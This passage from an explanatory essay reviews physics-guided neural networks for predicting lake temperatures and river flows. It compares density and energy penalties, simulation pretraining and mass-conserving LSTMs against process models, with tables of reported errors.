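| General Lake Model | 1.69 | almost none | 2.77 |
| Network without physics | 1.18 | 73% | 2.07 |
| Network with the lake model's output | below 1.18 | 72% | 1.93 |
| The same network with the penalty | 0.73 | almost none | 1.79 |

In Lake Mendota, adding the lake model's output and adding the penalty each reduced the error by 0.14 °C. The violation rates are harder to interpret because they count any reversal in density, however small. When a lake has mixed to nearly the same temperature throughout, a tiny error can produce one. Still, a temperature profile with denser water on top is of little use to a scientist studying how the lake mixes, however accurate it is on average.

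The results only partly support the expectation that the constraint helps most when data are scarcest. Karpatne and colleagues reduced the training data for Mille Lacs in steps from 3,000 measurements to 800. Below 1,500, the network without physics did worse than the General Lake Model. The network with the penalty was clearly the most accurate at 1,500 and 1,250, but at 800 it was no more accurate than the hybrid without it. The only calibration of the General Lake Model that the researchers describe used 3,000 measurements, so the hybrids probably drew on more data than the smaller training sets suggest.

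A penalty discourages violations of the density rule but doesn't prevent them. Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, built the rule into the network. For example, a network can predict the density at the surface and then an increase of zero or more at each step down. Daw and colleagues wanted to measure uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of a network and records how much its predictions vary. All of these predictions obey the density rule because it is built in.

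### Balancing the lake's heat

The density rule concerns a single day. Jia, Willard and colleagues (2018), in *Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems*, added a law that connects one day with the next. They used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which works through the days in order and carries a memory forward. Energy conservation requires that

change in the lake's heat = absorbed sunlight + absorbed radiation from the atmosphere − radiation from the lake − heat lost by evaporation − heat lost directly to the air

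The researchers calculate the left side from the predicted temperatures at all depths and the right side from the weather and the predicted surface temperature, so this penalty doesn't need measured water temperatures either.

The equation leaves out smaller flows, such as heat from the sediment and groundwater. Jia and colleagues therefore penalised a mismatch only above a threshold, which they set to the largest daily mismatch in the General Lake Model. If the threshold were 50 watts per square metre, a mismatch of 70 would count as 20, and a mismatch of 40 would count as zero. They applied the penalty only on ice-free days, because ice and snow change how a lake gains and loses heat.

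They also pretrained some networks on temperatures that the General Lake Model had simulated for Lake Mendota with generic settings. These simulations were poor, with an error of 2.95 °C against real measurements. The team then trained on real measurements from 1980 to 1991 and 2003 to 2014, and tested on the years between. Comparing the four combinations separates the effects of the two methods:

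| Network | Error with about 160 measurements | Error with 8,037 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| With the energy penalty | 2.16 | 1.47 |
| With pretraining | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| With both | 1.59 | 1.38 |

With about 160 measurements, pretraining alone reduced the error by 0.66 °C and the energy penalty alone reduced it by 0.15 °C. Adding the penalty to a pretrained network reduced the error by a further 0.06 °C, less than the typical variation between repeated runs. With all 8,037 measurements, the penalty made almost no difference, much like the true constraint in the simple example.

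In *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020) trained networks on as few as 16 measurements. With 16, the plain network's error was 4.62 °C, far worse than the uncalibrated lake model's. The energy penalty reduced the error to 4.11 °C, and pretraining reduced it further to 2.06 °C. However, the researchers drew these 16 measurements at random from 23 years. Sixteen measurements from one summer would provide much less information about other seasons and years.

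The comparison with the process model is less certain because it depends on how well that model is calibrated. After calibration on all the training data, the General Lake Model had an error of 2.25 °C in the 2018 paper and 1.84 °C in the 2020 paper. The pretrained network was still more accurate overall, with an error of 1.38 °C, but the calibrated lake model was more accurate in winter and in the top 6 m.

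### Learning from the wrong lake

A network can learn from a simulation without reproducing all its errors. The network that Jia and colleagues pretrained on simulations from the General Lake Model had an error of 2.46 °C before it was trained on any real measurements, compared with 2.95 °C for the simulations themselves. The General Lake Model divides the water into layers that grow, shrink, split and merge, which can create artificial jumps in temperature at depth. The network learned a smoother version of the same behaviour that was closer to the real lake.

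To see how wrong a simulation could be and still help, the researchers pretrained networks on lakes of three shapes. The cone was close to Mendota's real shape, but the barrel and the martini glass were not. All the networks in the comparison used the energy penalty:

| Shape of the simulated lake | No measurements | 16 measurements | About 160 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | n/a | 4.11 | 2.15 |
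| Cone | 2.47 | 2.06 | 1.60 |
| Barrel | 3.24 | 2.06 | 1.62 |
| Martini glass | 5.34 | 3.03 | 2.22 |

Sixteen measurements were enough to correct the model pretrained on the barrel simulation. Pretraining on the martini glass simulation helped with 16 measurements, but no longer did with 160. With all the data, the error was 1.46 °C, practically the same as the 1.47 °C without pretraining. A bad simulation therefore did no lasting harm here, unlike the false constraint in the simple example, because pretraining only sets the starting weights, which later training can change.

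A penalty applies throughout training, so its weight matters. In the 2018 experiments, Jia and colleagues found that raising the energy penalty's weight from 0 to 0.02 improved accuracy, but very large weights produced high error. The density penalty's weight had little effect on accuracy until it exceeded 3,000, when the error rose sharply. At such weights, training favours physical consistency over fitting the measurements. The energy equation is also incomplete, so enforcing it too strictly forces the network to account for the missing heat flows in some other way.

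Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024), in *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*, describe similar difficulties elsewhere. A penalty can conflict with the measurements or make it harder for training to find good weights. Simulations can also leave out important parts of the real system, and most process models of streams, for example, do not explicitly represent dams and reservoirs. One remedy is to pretrain the network on simulations with many different settings, so that it doesn't start out fitted to a single wrong one.

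### Seasons and years unlike the training data

The tests so far are weak evidence of how well the networks would predict lake temperatures in a warmer climate. In all of them, the test years lay between two blocks of training years. A network that predicts the 1990s well after training on the decades on either side may still fail in a summer hotter than any in its training data.

*Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature* (2019), by Read and colleagues, compared a network that had both the energy penalty and pretraining with a plain network and a process model. According to the 2024 review by Karpatne and colleagues, the physics-guided network did significantly better than the other two when the test years or seasons had very different weather from the training data.

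However, Read and colleagues found that, on the two lakes they studied in detail, the physics-guided network was the most accurate only when the pretraining data varied more than the data from the training period. The energy penalty was evidently not enough by itself. The simulations probably gave the network examples of hot or cold conditions missing from the measurements. If so, much of the benefit came from the wider range of conditions, and the network was extrapolating less than its real training data would suggest.

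An experiment with Florida weather shows that pretraining on simulations doesn't replace local measurements. Jia and colleagues pretrained networks on a simulated lake in Florida's climate and applied them without further training to Mendota, where winters are far colder. The errors were about 9 °C. After further training on about 160 measurements from Mendota, the error fell to 1.93 °C for the network without the energy penalty and 1.76 °C for the one with it. Both errors were lower than those of the same networks without pretraining, but higher than those of networks pretrained with Wisconsin weather.

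Read and colleagues also extended their comparison to 68 lakes. The median error was 1.65 °C for the physics-guided network, 1.78 °C for the plain network and 2.03 °C for the process model. In a few lakes, the plain network or the process model was more accurate. Adding physics reduced the median error by about 7% compared with the plain network, a much smaller gain than one might expect from the tests with 16 measurements.

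### Floods larger than any in training

Hydrologists have run a more direct test of extrapolation on rivers. Many of them expected that networks without physics would fail in extreme floods, since a flood larger than any in the training data is by definition outside the sampled conditions. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested this on 498 American river basins. They compared four models:

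- A standard LSTM predicts each day's flow from the weather of the past year and facts about the basin, such as its soil and vegetation.
- A mass-conserving LSTM does the same but has to account for all the water.
- The Sacramento model represents a basin as a few connected stores of water.
- The US National Water Model simulates water on and under the land in much more detail.

The mass-conserving network is an example of a constraint in the model's form. Its memory cells hold amounts of water, and each day it calculates

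new stores = old stores + rainfall − outflow

The network sets each cell's share of the water, but the shares always add up to one. One cell collects water that never reaches the river, such as water that evaporates.

The researchers classified every year in every basin by the return period of its largest flow. A flow with a 100-year return period has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. They trained the two networks and the Sacramento model only on years with a return period of five years or less, then tested them on years with larger floods, including 84 cases where the return period exceeded 100 years.

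All the models made larger errors on rarer floods, but the Sacramento model's errors grew faster than the networks'. The standard LSTM had the lowest average error in most categories. The National Water Model was slightly better for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, but its developers had not excluded large floods from its calibration. The mass-conserving network did worse than the standard LSTM in the years with large floods. The journal has attached a corrigendum to the paper, which is worth checking before relying on the exact comparisons.

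This surprised Frame and colleagues, who had expected the mass constraint to help. When more rain falls than its training data contained, nothing prevents a standard LSTM from failing to account for some of the water, while the mass-conserving version has to store it or release it. But they point out that an LSTM can already represent a very wide range of functions, and that a constraint can only narrow that range. A constraint helps if it makes a good function easier to find. This is compatible with the argument about variance, because a large training set leaves less variance to remove. In one of their other experiments, the networks trained on 15 years of daily flows from all 498 basins, or about 2.7 million rows.

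Training on many basins probably also made the test floods more similar to the training data. The floods were larger than anything in the same basin's training years, but not necessarily larger than the flows in other basins. A network could learn from a wet basin how a dry one might respond to exceptional rain. The researchers calibrated the Sacramento model separately for each basin, so it could not learn in this way. Its poor result therefore does not show that physical knowledge is useless for predicting floods. The comparison between the two networks is fairer because both trained on the same basins.

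### Conserving water when the rainfall data are wrong

Every river basin conserves water, but the measurements may not balance. Suppose 600 mm of water flows out of a basin in a year and gauges record only 500 mm of rain, because they missed a storm or because a spring brings in water from outside. A mass-conserving network cannot predict 600 mm from 500. If the gauges record too much rain, the network can send the excess to the cell for lost water, though it has to learn how much to send. A standard network can learn to scale the flow up or down.

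The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that this might explain why networks predict river flow better than traditional models, which also have to balance their water. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested his idea with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet has more rain across much of the eastern United States, so at least one of the two must be wrong. They trained the models on each dataset in turn and tested them on ten other years. The scores are median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies over 530 basins, which hydrologists calculate in the same way as R²:

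| Model | Daymet rainfall | NLDAS rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sacramento model | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation seems to reduce skill overall, but explains only a small part of the gap between the networks and the Sacramento model. In the table, it accounts for at most 0.01 of the 0.12 gap.

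Even the small loss is not consistent. On the Kling–Gupta efficiency, another common score, the standard network was better in 323 basins and the mass-conserving one in 208 with Daymet rainfall, but with NLDAS the mass-conserving network was better in 282 basins and the standard one in 249. With Daymet, which probably overestimates rainfall, the mass-conserving network was also slightly more accurate about total flow over the whole test period. Both networks had evidently learned to correct for much of the error in the rainfall data, which the Sacramento model could not do. *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network (2023)* describes a wider question as unsettled, namely whether such networks should conserve water.

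The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast with the lakes. The energy penalty helped noticeably when a network had 16 measurements and hardly at all when it had 8,037, and the river networks had far more. The constraints also differed in strictness, since Jia's penalty tolerated a mismatch up to a threshold, while the mass-conserving network had to balance the recorded water exactly.

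### Spurious models that obey the law

A constraint removes only the models that violate it. A network that predicted 10 °C at every depth on every day of the year would never put denser water above lighter water, but it would be useless. Satisfying one law also doesn't guarantee satisfying another. Jia and colleagues found that their network with the energy penalty still made many predictions that put denser water above lighter water. Adding the density penalty reduced the share of neighbouring depths in the wrong order to 0.21%.

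Different physical laws may also expose different shortcuts. The lake networks receive the day of the year as an input, so a network could learn the usual temperature for each date and make little use of the weather data. It would do well in ordinary years but fail in an unusually warm spring. The density rule would not expose this shortcut, because the usual temperatures for a date already place denser water below lighter water. The energy penalty might expose it, because the lake's predicted heat would rise too slowly in such a spring for the amount of sunshine, but only if the mismatch exceeded the threshold.

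Most of the earlier cases have no comparable law. No equation connects brain activity with suicidal thoughts, or a patient's blood tests with recovery on an antipsychotic. Doctors know that the marker in the corner of a chest X-ray should not affect the diagnosis, but enforcing that rule would not remove a network's other shortcuts.
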